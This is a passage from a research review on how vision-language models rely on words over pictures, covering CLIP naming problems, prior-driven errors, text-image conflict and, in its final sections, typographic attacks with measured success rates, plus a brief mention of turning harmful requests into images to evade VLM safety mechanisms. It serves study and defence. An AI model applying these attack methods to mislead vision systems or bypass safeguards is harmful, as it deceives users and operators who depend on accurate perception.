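Ge and colleagues took the missing context from WordNet's hierarchy. They first identified uncertain answers by checking whether CLIP's choice changed when they used different sentences around the class names or flipped the picture. Where its choice changed, CLIP was right about only 21.6% of the pictures. For these pictures, they added the broader class to each name, so that "tusker" became a kind of elephant, and also tried narrower classes, such as "hot-air balloon" for "balloon". Accuracy on the uncertain pictures rose to 38.7%, and overall ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points. The method needs a hierarchy that covers the classes,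 but no labelled images.

Another approach is to have a language model describe each class. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) gives the usual form, "a photo of" the class followed by "which has" and a visible feature. The description can separate two senses of a class name if the language model picks the right one, but it can also introduce errors. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, Liang and Davis (2025) found that a language model sometimes mistook the class "hay" for the greeting "hey". Mentioning the broader class helped prevent this. Descriptions also don't always improve accuracy. On photographs of food, hand-written sentences reached 93.9%, while two earlier methods based on descriptions reached 93.1% and 93.7%.

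General descriptions often fail to separate similar classes. For example, butterflies and dragonflies both have two pairs of wings. Liang and Davis therefore have the language model compare each class with its neighbours in the hierarchy. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (Yi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) generates such comparisons only for the ten pairs among CLIP's five best matches. It also tries several synonyms for each class and uses the one that best fits the picture, since CLIP may score a name too low if it was rare in the training captions.

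Liang and Davis also measured how serious the remaining mistakes were by counting how far up the hierarchy one must go to find a class that includes both the right answer and the wrong one. On ImageNet, CLIP made fewer serious mistakes by this measure than vision transformers trained on ImageNet's labels. Language supervision may therefore make errors milder even when it makes them more frequent. But the measure somewhat favours CLIP, because the hierarchy follows the meanings of words, and two things with closely related names can still look very different.

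All of these repairs need a name that CLIP's text encoder can use. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* reports that CLIP had only 3% accuracy when classifying photographs of living things by scientific names such as "Cristidiscoidea". The paper's method replaces each name with visual words, chosen from a list of about 600 using a few pictures of the class. This raised accuracy to 7.25%. The list was mostly about people, which may be partly why the gain was so small.

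## When a language model answers from names instead of the picture

Words can pull a vision-language model's answers away from the picture. Renaming a class can't correct these mistakes, because the model doesn't choose from a list of class names. Sometimes the picture shows something the model has no word for, and teaching it a word should help. A familiar name can also create an expectation, such as yellow for a banana. Asking about "the object" instead of "the banana" should then make the answer more accurate. If the prompt contains a sentence that contradicts the picture, removing that sentence should restore the right answer.

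### Matching things with and without names

A thing is nameable if the model has learned a word for it and can use that word. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much nameability matters by giving VLMs a task that doesn't require words. The model is given two pictures, one with a point marked "REF" and the other with four points marked A to D. It has to pick the point that corresponds to REF, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

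For a direct answer, the researchers began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (" so that it had to continue with a letter. For a reasoned answer, they asked it to think step by step before choosing. They also obtained answers without using the model's text. At each layer of the language model, they took the vectors for the image patches around the five points and chose whichever of A to D had vectors most similar to REF's. They reported the result from the layer where this worked best, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

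They used three kinds of picture. Photographs of 18 kinds of object came with matching points already marked. The team sorted the points by hand into those with well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. Drawings showed either common shapes, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles. Portraits showed either celebrities the model could identify or people who don't exist. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the model couldn't match them by sex or ethnicity.

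The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Things to match | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object points with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object points without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
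| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

With squiggles, the language model's own features were enough to find the right match 86.1% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 57.1% of the time. The encoder had therefore passed on enough detail, and the language model failed to use it. Reasoning lowered its accuracy by 19 percentage points. For the 2-billion-parameter version, reasoning raised accuracy on common shapes from 54.1% to 97.3% but did not help with squiggles.

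The written reasoning suggests why. A model that compares descriptions instead of pictures can't separate two things it has described in the same words. When asked about a point on an aeroplane's nose, the smallest Qwen3-VL model called it the "nose cone", found the nose cone in the second picture and answered correctly. For an unnamed point on a car, it described both options B and D as the "top of the rear window", though B was at the bottom, and then picked B. It described the top of one squiggle as "roof-like" and found the same feature in the wrong option.

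Names aren't the only difference between the two groups. Two squiggles look more alike than a star and a circle do, and matching by internal features was also less accurate for things without names. A fairer measure is how much less accurate the model's better answer was than matching by its own features. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this gap was 3.3 percentage points for named object points and 13.7 for unnamed ones, and 0.1 for common shapes and 29.0 for squiggles. For faces, the gap was nearly the same for named (7.6) and unnamed (8.4), though the difference was larger in the smaller versions of the model. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, except InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B on the photographs, where both did little better than guessing when they answered directly.

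Shahgir and colleagues also asked models to find a painting in the same style as another, counting two works as the same style if one artist painted both. After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it could not. This is weaker evidence for the role of names, because matching by features was also much more accurate for painters the model knew (68.2% against 51.2%). Painters with a distinctive style may be easier both to recognise and to match.

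### Words for image patches

A language model's last step turns a vector into a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to vectors from earlier layers to find the word each is closest to. Shahgir and colleagues used it on the vectors for image patches.

For one patch of a star in Gemma 3 12B, the first 30 or so layers gave irrelevant words such as "and". Later layers gave "triangle" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34 and "five" in the deepest layers. A patch of a singer's face gave his name and then his band, and a patch of a squiggle gave "legs".

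To compare whole shapes, the researchers collected the top word for every patch of a shape and measured how little two shapes' sets of words, A and B, had in common:

$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, {star, pointed, red} and {circle, round, red} share one of five distinct words, so D is 0.8. The sets {legs, line, red} and {legs, line, black} share two of four, so D is 0.5, and these two shapes are harder to tell apart by their words. Common shapes and celebrities had a higher average D than squiggles and unknown faces in both models tested, including in the late layers where the words make sense.

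These measurements show that words for familiar things are available inside the model, but not that the model needs them to answer correctly. The model might produce clear words for a familiar shape and answer well about it for separate reasons. Testing this requires giving an unfamiliar thing a name.

### Teaching names and teaching the task

Shahgir and colleagues trained copies of two small models to name ten squiggles. Some copies learned ordinary nouns such as "cup" and "anchor", some learned people's names such as "John" and "Mary", and some learned random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Each training question used a single picture with one or two shapes, so these copies never practised matching shapes across two pictures. Other copies learned no names and practised the matching task on 1,000 pairs of pictures of squiggles. The table shows how often each model matched squiggles correctly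 when answering directly.

| Extra training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings as names | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns as names | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| Matching task, tested on new squiggles | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Every set of names helped, even meaningless strings. One Qwen model had learned ordinary nouns as names. In its written reasoning, it called both REF and option D a brick, then chose D. The names that worked best differed between models, and the reason is unclear.

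Some of the gain, though, could come from sharper features rather than from having names to compare. Matching by internal features also became more accurate after the models learned names. To give ten squiggles different names, a model has to find the visual differences between them, much as an encoder has to separate a husky from a wolf when their captions differ.

Training on the matching task worked better than training on any names, and the improvement carried over to shapes the models had never seen. On simple mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 36.8% to 99.0%. On the most complex mazes, it reached 62.8% and Gemma 3 4B reached 81.1%. Neither model had learned names for any of these shapes. The logit lens results are also evidence against Qwen having invented its own labels, because the words for different squiggles were less distinct in the Qwen model trained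 on the task than in the one trained on ordinary nouns.

Shahgir and colleagues call the original failure a learned shortcut rather than a fixed limit because 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model with the same architecture to compare shapes directly. Ordinary training probably rewards naming because most questions about pictures concern things that have names. When naming is enough to answer those questions, training puts little pressure on the model to learn another method.

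Training on squiggles taught the models to compare them directly, but it did not remove the shortcut everywhere. After this training, Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 41.1% to 60.4% on unknown faces and from 77.1% to 89.8% on celebrities. On photographs of objects such as bicycles and cars, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 52.3% for points with names but only from 32.4% to 38.1% for points without. The advantage of having a name grew from about 4 percentage points to 14, and Gemma 3 4B showed the same tendency.

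### When a familiar name brings an expectation

A model that recognises something in an image may answer from what it knows about such things in general. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading VLMs of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were right about every unaltered image. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer the researchers had predicted from the usual version or the surrounding pattern.

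The average includes optical illusions, where guessing yes or no gives 50% accuracy. Without them, the average would be about 11%. Accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2.12%.

Perfect scores on unaltered images don't prove that the models can count legs, since they could be recalling that pumas have four. Vo and colleagues provide better evidence with a linear classifier fitted to the output of image encoders, which counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. The encoders must have come from other models, because the companies behind these five keep theirs private. The result suggests that, for legs, an encoder can preserve the detail that the final answer gets wrong.

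The picture's context also affects the models' answers. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of predicted wrong answers fell to 35.12%. When they instead wrote the subject's name on the altered image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. But language doesn't explain all the errors. One test used made-up grids, so no name or remembered fact could have suggested an answer. The number of marks per cell followed a pattern that a single cell broke. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern.

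Xie and Alanwar isolated the effect of naming the object. They recoloured objects in photographs, producing purple bananas and green stop signs, and drew a box around each object. They then showed six open VLMs the same picture with either the question "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?"

The models reported the colour shown in 64% to 79% of the recoloured pictures. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of the right colour by 0.04 to 0.09. For things without a usual colour, such as cups and umbrellas, naming the object made no difference or raised the probability by up to 0.09, perhaps because the name helps a model find the object. If the name helps with bananas too, the expectation that they are yellow may lower the probability by more than the measured drop. A model asked about "the object" can also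 still recognise a banana and may already expect yellow, so the comparison measures only the added effect of the word.

As Xie and Alanwar removed more of the colour from the pictures, the word's effect grew in five of the six models, from between 6% and 12% of the probability of a right answer to between 10% and 36%. This may help to reconcile their results with those of Vo and colleagues. An extra leg is a small detail that a model finds only by counting, so it is weaker visual evidence against the model's expectation than a purple banana, which is obvious at a glance.

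### Showing the model that appearances count

If a VLM can detect a detail but still gives the usual answer, examples in the prompt might be enough to correct it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using questions about number, colour, shape, direction and position. Some pictures matched the usual expectation, and others violated it. Each question came after up to 32 other pictures with their correct answers. The researchers balanced these examples so that, where possible, every answer came up equally often and half of the pictures were ordinary.

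Given 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points on pictures that violated expectations and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the pictures that violated expectations and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, they should have helped with both kinds of picture. The models' parameters didn't change, so the models must already have had much of the visual ability.

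The counting results give some reason for caution, because accuracy rose by about 30 points in both models on animals with an unusual number of legs but fell by 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals. The examples may have led the models to expect unusual numbers of legs as well as to look more carefully. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained much less, and shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference, so they can hardly have been learning from the examples' content.

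Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help, and that some models questioned whether the examples were valid. Their result may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the two groups tested different models. It may also differ because an unbalanced set of strange pictures can look like mistakes, whereas Wang and colleagues' mixture shows that either answer is possible. Nobody has yet run both kinds of prompt on the same models to separate these explanations.

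Showing a model the unaltered picture for comparison is less reliable, and results from one kind of altered image are a poor guide to another. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on altered images from several fields, first alone and then next to the originals. With the originals, GPT-5's accuracy on counting rose from about 15% to 27%, but its accuracy on industrial images, already 85%, rose by only one point. For Claude Sonnet 4, the originals raised accuracy on counting by 9 points but lowered it by 5 on medical images and by 8 on questions about whether something was present.

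### When a sentence contradicts the picture

A model's answer can be swayed by an expectation it learned in training or by a sentence in the prompt that contradicts the picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) also separates misleading text from conflicts with a model's stored knowledge. The difference matters for judging the answer because a sentence in the prompt may be true, and a model that follows a clear statement over a blurred picture could be making a sensible choice.

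Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs a picture, a question and a false description that implied a wrong answer, with a warning that the text might contain errors. They measured the preference for text on questions where the model gave one answer from the picture alone and another from the text alone:

$$\text{text preference}=\frac{p_{text}}{p_{text}+p_{image}}$$

$p_{text}$ is the share of these questions on which the model, given both text and picture, repeated its text-only answer, and $p_{image}$ is the share on which it repeated its picture-only answer. On questions about everyday photographs, the preference for text was 85.5% in the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 27.1% in GPT-4o and 9.6% in Claude Sonnet. False text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.9% to 68.2%. So what Deng and colleagues call "blind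 faith in text" was far from universal, even among these older models.

Telling a model to focus on the image made little difference. In Qwen2-VL-7B, text preference was 14.2% with that instruction and 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text. Putting the text before the picture made another model, Phi-3.5, follow the text more often. Training on 1,000 examples worked much better. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%, but lowered its accuracy with true text from 92.3% to 87.6%. The training set included questions with true, false and irrelevant descriptions, and some questions without pictures.

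Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found that VLMs favoured text over the image on simple questions and moved towards the image as questions became more complex. Depending on the task and model, the share of answers that followed the image ranged from 74.4 percentage points below the share that followed the text to 56.8 points above it.

### How much weight the sentence deserves

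A preference for text is an error only if the text deserves less trust than the model gives it. Psychologists have a standard for this, which Xie and Alanwar applied to VLMs. Suppose the picture and the sentence are two cues to the same quantity, with typical errors $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_t$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the picture's weight is

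$$w_{image}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_t^2}$$

and the sentence gets the rest. If the picture's typical error is 0.05 and the sentence's is 0.10, the picture's weight is 0.01 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.8. When the picture suggests 0.50 and the sentence 0.60, the best answer is then 0.52.

In the experiment, the picture showed a red marker on a ruler that ran from 0 to 1, and a sentence said where the marker was. Xie and Alanwar made the marker blurrier or the sentence vaguer in six steps each, from an exact position to a range half the length of the ruler. They first measured each model's errors with one cue at a time. Then they showed both cues, disagreeing by 0.05 or 0.10, and calculated from the answers how much weight the model gave the picture.

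They plotted this actual weight against the ideal one. A slope of 1 means that a model adjusts to changes in reliability as much as it should, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Against the formula above, the six models' slopes ran from 0.23 to 0.99. But "between 0.4 and 0.6" doesn't describe a bell curve, because it rules out everything outside the range. Against an ideal that takes this into account, all the slopes were lower:

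| Model | Slope against the bell-curve ideal | Slope against the range ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models moved in the right direction, but 39% to 78% of their answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence rather than an average of the text and the image. A model that copies the text in 70 of 100 answers and reads the ruler in the other 30 has an average image weight of 0.3, although it never combines the two.

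The models also gave the picture too much weight in some conditions. When the marker was sharp and the sentence gave its exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B put 0.70 of the weight on the picture, when nearly all of it should have gone to the sentence. But without the ruler's markings, five of the models gave the picture an average weight of at most 0.07, where the ideal was between 0.02 and 0.20.

### Strong evidence or a bias towards text

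A model might follow a sentence because it favours text in general, or because this particular sentence is easier to use than the picture. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the two. They took 2,765 questions with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another, and measured how strongly four small VLMs preferred the passage's answer. They described this preference, s, as a sum:

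$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

The term $s$ is the log odds of the passage's answer, so the model favours that answer when $s$ is positive. The last term, $\pi_0$, is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The evidence from the text, $e_T$, is how far the passage alone shifts that preference, and $e_V$ is the shift from the picture alone. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ capture any bias towards one source and are the same for all questions in a dataset.

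Suppose the model starts with no preference between two answers. The passage's evidence is 4 and the picture's is −2, where a negative value favours the other answer. If the model gives the text a weight of 0.6 and the picture a weight of 1, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4. The passage's answer then has a probability of about 60%, even though the model is biased towards the picture.

These numbers are close to what Barua and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs. In every model and dataset, the undamaged passage supplied between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much evidence as the undamaged picture. This is unsurprising because the answer is written in the passage, while the picture has to be interpreted. Two of the four models consistently gave the picture more weight than the text. The other two had smaller biases, mostly towards text or close to neutral.

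The researchers fitted the two weights on examples in which they had damaged only the picture or only the passage. The formula then accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in new examples where both were damaged. A rule that simply follows the stronger source did clearly worse. These results are compatible with the many copied answers in the ruler experiment because the two studies measured different things. A model can use both sources to decide how probable each answer is and still give one source's answer unchanged.

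The result makes "blind faith" a misleading name for much of this behaviour, but it doesn't make it harmless. The formula measures evidence by its effect on the model, so a model that processes images poorly gets little evidence from even a clear picture. The formula also counts a false passage as strong evidence if it sways the model's answer.

### Evidence from the newest models

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, or commercial models that are now at least a year old. Vision is still a weak point in general tests at the end of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 frontier models and their faster versions on simple questions about text and pictures. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and four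 closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text or symbols.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of errors that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all made. On each of three attempts, all three models answered that the chains between some horses and a plough were slack, when the picture showed them pulled tight. These examples don't show how common such errors are.

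Neither benchmark compares things with and without names, or ordinary pictures with altered ones, so these errors could have quite different causes. The trends with model size within older model families also go in opposite directions. As Qwen3-VL grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the shortfall of its answers relative to its internal features narrowed from 45.2 to 29.0 points for squiggles and from 29.7 to 8.4 for unknown faces. But Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. A larger model may be better at using visual details that have no name, and may also have learned more about what a puma normally looks like.

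## Typographic attacks and how often they succeed

In a typographic attack, someone places written words in a scene or image to make a model answer according to the words instead of what the scene contains. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the answer that the writing suggests, so any other wrong answer counts as a failed attack.

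Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the typographic attack after noticing that the model was using text in images to classify them. Attackers could already fool image models with pixel-level adversarial examples, which change many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. They could also use an adversarial patch, a sticker with a pattern that a computer has tuned until models report, for instance, a toaster wherever the sticker appears. A typographic attack is easy to see and needs no computer, but it only works on models that have learned to read. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attack needs no tuning to a particular model and works on many models that can read.

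Text in an image can also contain instructions. *Reading Between the Pixels* studies harmful requests that attackers turn into images to get past a VLM's safety mechanisms. Typographic attacks instead use text to give the model false information about what the image shows.

### The first success rates

Goh and colleagues first put handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed CLIP's answer. To measure how often, they then overlaid text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet images. They classified the images with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to labelled examples. For a target class c and a piece of text w, the success rate is

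$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{images with } f(x)\neq c \text{ and } f(x+w)=c}{\text{all images}}$$

where f(x) is the top class for the original image and f(x + w) is the top class after adding the text. An image that the classifier already assigned to the target class doesn't count as a success. Without any added text, the classifier was right about 74.2% of the images.

| Target class | Added text | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
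|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

In one example, CLIP assigned a photograph of a Chihuahua a 17.5% probability for "Chihuahua" and 14.3% for "miniature pinscher". When "pizza" was written on the photograph eight times, CLIP assigned 83.7% to "pizza" and 1.5% to "Chihuahua". "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also entered the top five, so the word had shifted the classification towards food in general.

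These success rates are for unusually effective words, and a word picked at random would presumably do worse. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text, and "shark" and "pizza" by searching ImageNet's short class names for ones that worked well. Their best attack succeeded 97% of the time.

The linear probe uses no class names and no text encoder, so the text added to the image can only have changed the probe's prediction by changing the image embedding. Replacing class names with labelled examples therefore doesn't stop a typographic attack, although it does remove the ambiguity of a name like "crane".

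### Why "meow" works

A simple filter that looked for class names in pictures would miss "meow" and "$$$", which, unlike "shark", are not part of the names of their target classes. The neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price" and "cheap", so the attack seems to work through whatever the encoder associates with the text.

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, ask whether models use a written word's meaning or only its appearance. They built word pairs, some with similar meanings but different appearances and others that look alike but differ in meaning. "Meow" looks nothing like "Siamese cat", so a resemblance between the words can't explain why it works as an attack. But the encoder may have learned the link from pictures of cats with "meow" printed on them, without representing "meow" as a sound.

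In other cases, the appearance of the written word may matter. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, wrote "beetle" on a picture of an apple, and CLIP chose "bee" from ImageNet's class names. Both are insects, but the two words also begin with the same three letters. In another picture, the word "web" led CLIP to choose "web site" instead of a spider's web. Size and clutter matter too. A small "bike" on a picture of an old car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" changed the answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

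### The Stroop effect

People also have trouble ignoring words. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more mistakes naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. When Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify pictures of such words by ink colour, it had a very high error rate.

The comparison is useful but limited. Someone who sees the word "red" in blue ink usually hesitates and then says "blue", because they know the experimenter wants the ink colour. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP can't take longer over a harder picture. It also has no separate instruction to ignore the word, and both "red" and "blue" match the picture. In people, the effect is mostly a delay. A note that reads "iPod" may distract someone who is looking at an apple, but they won't conclude that the apple is an iPod.

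If lack of time were the main problem, a VLM that reasons before it answers should do much better. Tests of this have had mixed results, described below.

### Pictures that contain their own captions

CLIP probably learned to read because many images on the web, such as book covers, posters and advertisements, contain words from their own captions. An encoder can match such an image to its caption by reading the words, without recognising anything else in the picture.

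Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text detector on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. The detector found text in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all image-caption pairs, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the image. On average, 15% of a caption's words appeared in the image, or 30% after allowing for the detector's spelling mistakes. According to Lin and colleagues, *T-MARS* (2023) had earlier assessed 500 examples by hand and found that 40% of the images contained text closely related to the caption.

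OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so these figures describe only the data behind its successors. But CLIP helped to select that data, because LAION's creators discarded image-caption pairs that it scored below 0.28 for similarity. Lin and colleagues tested how text in images affects this score by erasing the text and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas chosen without regard to text lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favoured images that contain the text of their captions, and so passed CLIP's sensitivity to written text on to later models.

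To test the effect of such captions, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs. With a convolutional image encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 22.8% after training on images without text, 20.4% on a random selection, and 7.1% when every image contained text. They then trained only on images with text and varied how much of it the captions repeated. Accuracy was 19.3% when the captions repeated none of the text and 1.2% when every caption word appeared in the image. The harm therefore comes mainly from captions that repeat the text, because they let the encoder match images to captions without learning what objects look like.

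A larger CLIP, trained on 107 million images without detectable text, was much worse at matching pictures of words to the words themselves. The average similarity between the two was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The text-free model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on about four times as many images. Discarding every image with text also loses useful examples, such as brand logos. *T-MARS* instead discards only images that match their captions mainly because of the text in them. Models trained on the remaining data did 2% better on ImageNet than models trained without any images containing text.

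### Ninety-nine encoders and a sticky note

The largest test with real handwriting is *SCAM*, by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025). Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 different words. The researchers made a second version of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's colour, and a third by adding the word back in a computer font.

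CLIP-style models had to choose between two labels for each photograph, the object and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and words in a computer font lowered it by 36. These averages include several weak models that recognised only about three quarters of the objects without a word and did no worse with one, perhaps because they could barely read. Models that were more than 90% accurate without the word chose the handwritten word over the object in about 31% of photographs.

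These rates aren't comparable with those of Goh and colleagues. In SCAM, the written word only has to score higher than one other label, while "pizza" had to score higher than all of ImageNet's other classes. But Goh and colleagues repeated each word eight times and chose words that worked well.

The encoders differed enormously. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so the written word won about two thirds of the time. The number of parameters made no clear difference, but several other things did:

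- **Training data.** An encoder trained on a large unfiltered collection scored 88.7% with the handwritten word. The same architecture scored 71.2% after training on the part of that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as well matched. Both were about 98% accurate without the word. This is what one would expect if CLIP's ratings favour images that contain their captions.
- **Training method.** SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and CLIP models 69.0% after training on the same data, though there were only two of each.
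- **Patch size.** Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally easier to fool, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters.
- **Size of the note.** Accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture.

The results also show that a model that reads well isn't necessarily easy to fool. The OpenCLIP model that matched pictures of words more closely than OpenAI's CLIP performed better in SCAM, scoring 74.7% compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

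An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose "clock" points along (1, 0) and "taxi" along (0, 1), and a photograph of a clock with a note reading "taxi" points along (c, w), where c and w are the strengths of the evidence from the clock and the word. The model answers "taxi" whenever w is greater than c. A model with c = 1 and w = 1.2 therefore answers "taxi". Another with c = 2 and w = 1.5 responds more strongly to the word but still answers "clock".

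### Models that answer in words

Westerhoff and colleagues also showed the photographs to VLMs and asked "What entity is depicted in the image?", again with two options. The table gives the accuracy of ten of the twelve models.

| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
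| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. The largest still reached 84.9%, so the encoder's output must contain enough information for a language model to identify the object. Larger language models generally did better, with exceptions such as Llama 3.2 Vision.

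Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that weak encoders make the smaller VLMs vulnerable, but their results give this only limited support. Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, and Google's SigLIP models scored 81% to 90% on their own, yet the 12-billion-parameter Gemma barely beat guessing. The researchers also trained a version of LLaVA that replaced its encoder, which had scored 33.9% on its own, with one that had scored 74.8%. With the handwritten word present, the new version scored 45.5% and the original 54.7%. This shows that a VLM isn't automatically as resistant as its encoder. It doesn't rule out a benefit from better encoders, because the new version was also less accurate without the word and the researchers tried only one small language model.

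SCAM doesn't distinguish models that handle text sensibly from models that ignore it. A self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian whatever is written nearby, but it also has to read speed limits. Waseda and colleagues therefore built RIO-Bench ("Read or Ignore"), which asks about both objects and text in the same photographs. For each question about objects, they asked which of four objects was present and added the name of one of the wrong options to the photograph, away from any existing text.

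The last column of the table shows accuracy on the altered photographs when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Waseda and colleagues took this prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024).

| Model | Original photograph | Misleading word added | Misleading word, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
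| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 73.8% |
| SmolVLM, 2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 57.6% |

Words closer in meaning to the right answer lowered accuracy more. For a picture of a traffic sign, for example, "fire hydrant" is closer than "boy". Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 71.5% with the most distant words and 58.0% with the closest. Part of this difference may not come from reading the words, since a traffic sign is easier to confuse with a fire hydrant than with a boy even when no word is added. SCAM's words are unrelated to the objects, so its results may understate how much a well-chosen word can lower accuracy.

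### What prompts can and can't do

Prompting models to reason step by step helped four of the six models in RIO-Bench and made the other two worse. It also lowered accuracy on questions about the text in unaltered photographs for five of the six, by as much as 13 percentage points. The prompt directs the model's attention to objects, which is the wrong focus when the question is about a sign. These results don't support the idea that typographic attacks succeed only because models answer without reasoning first.

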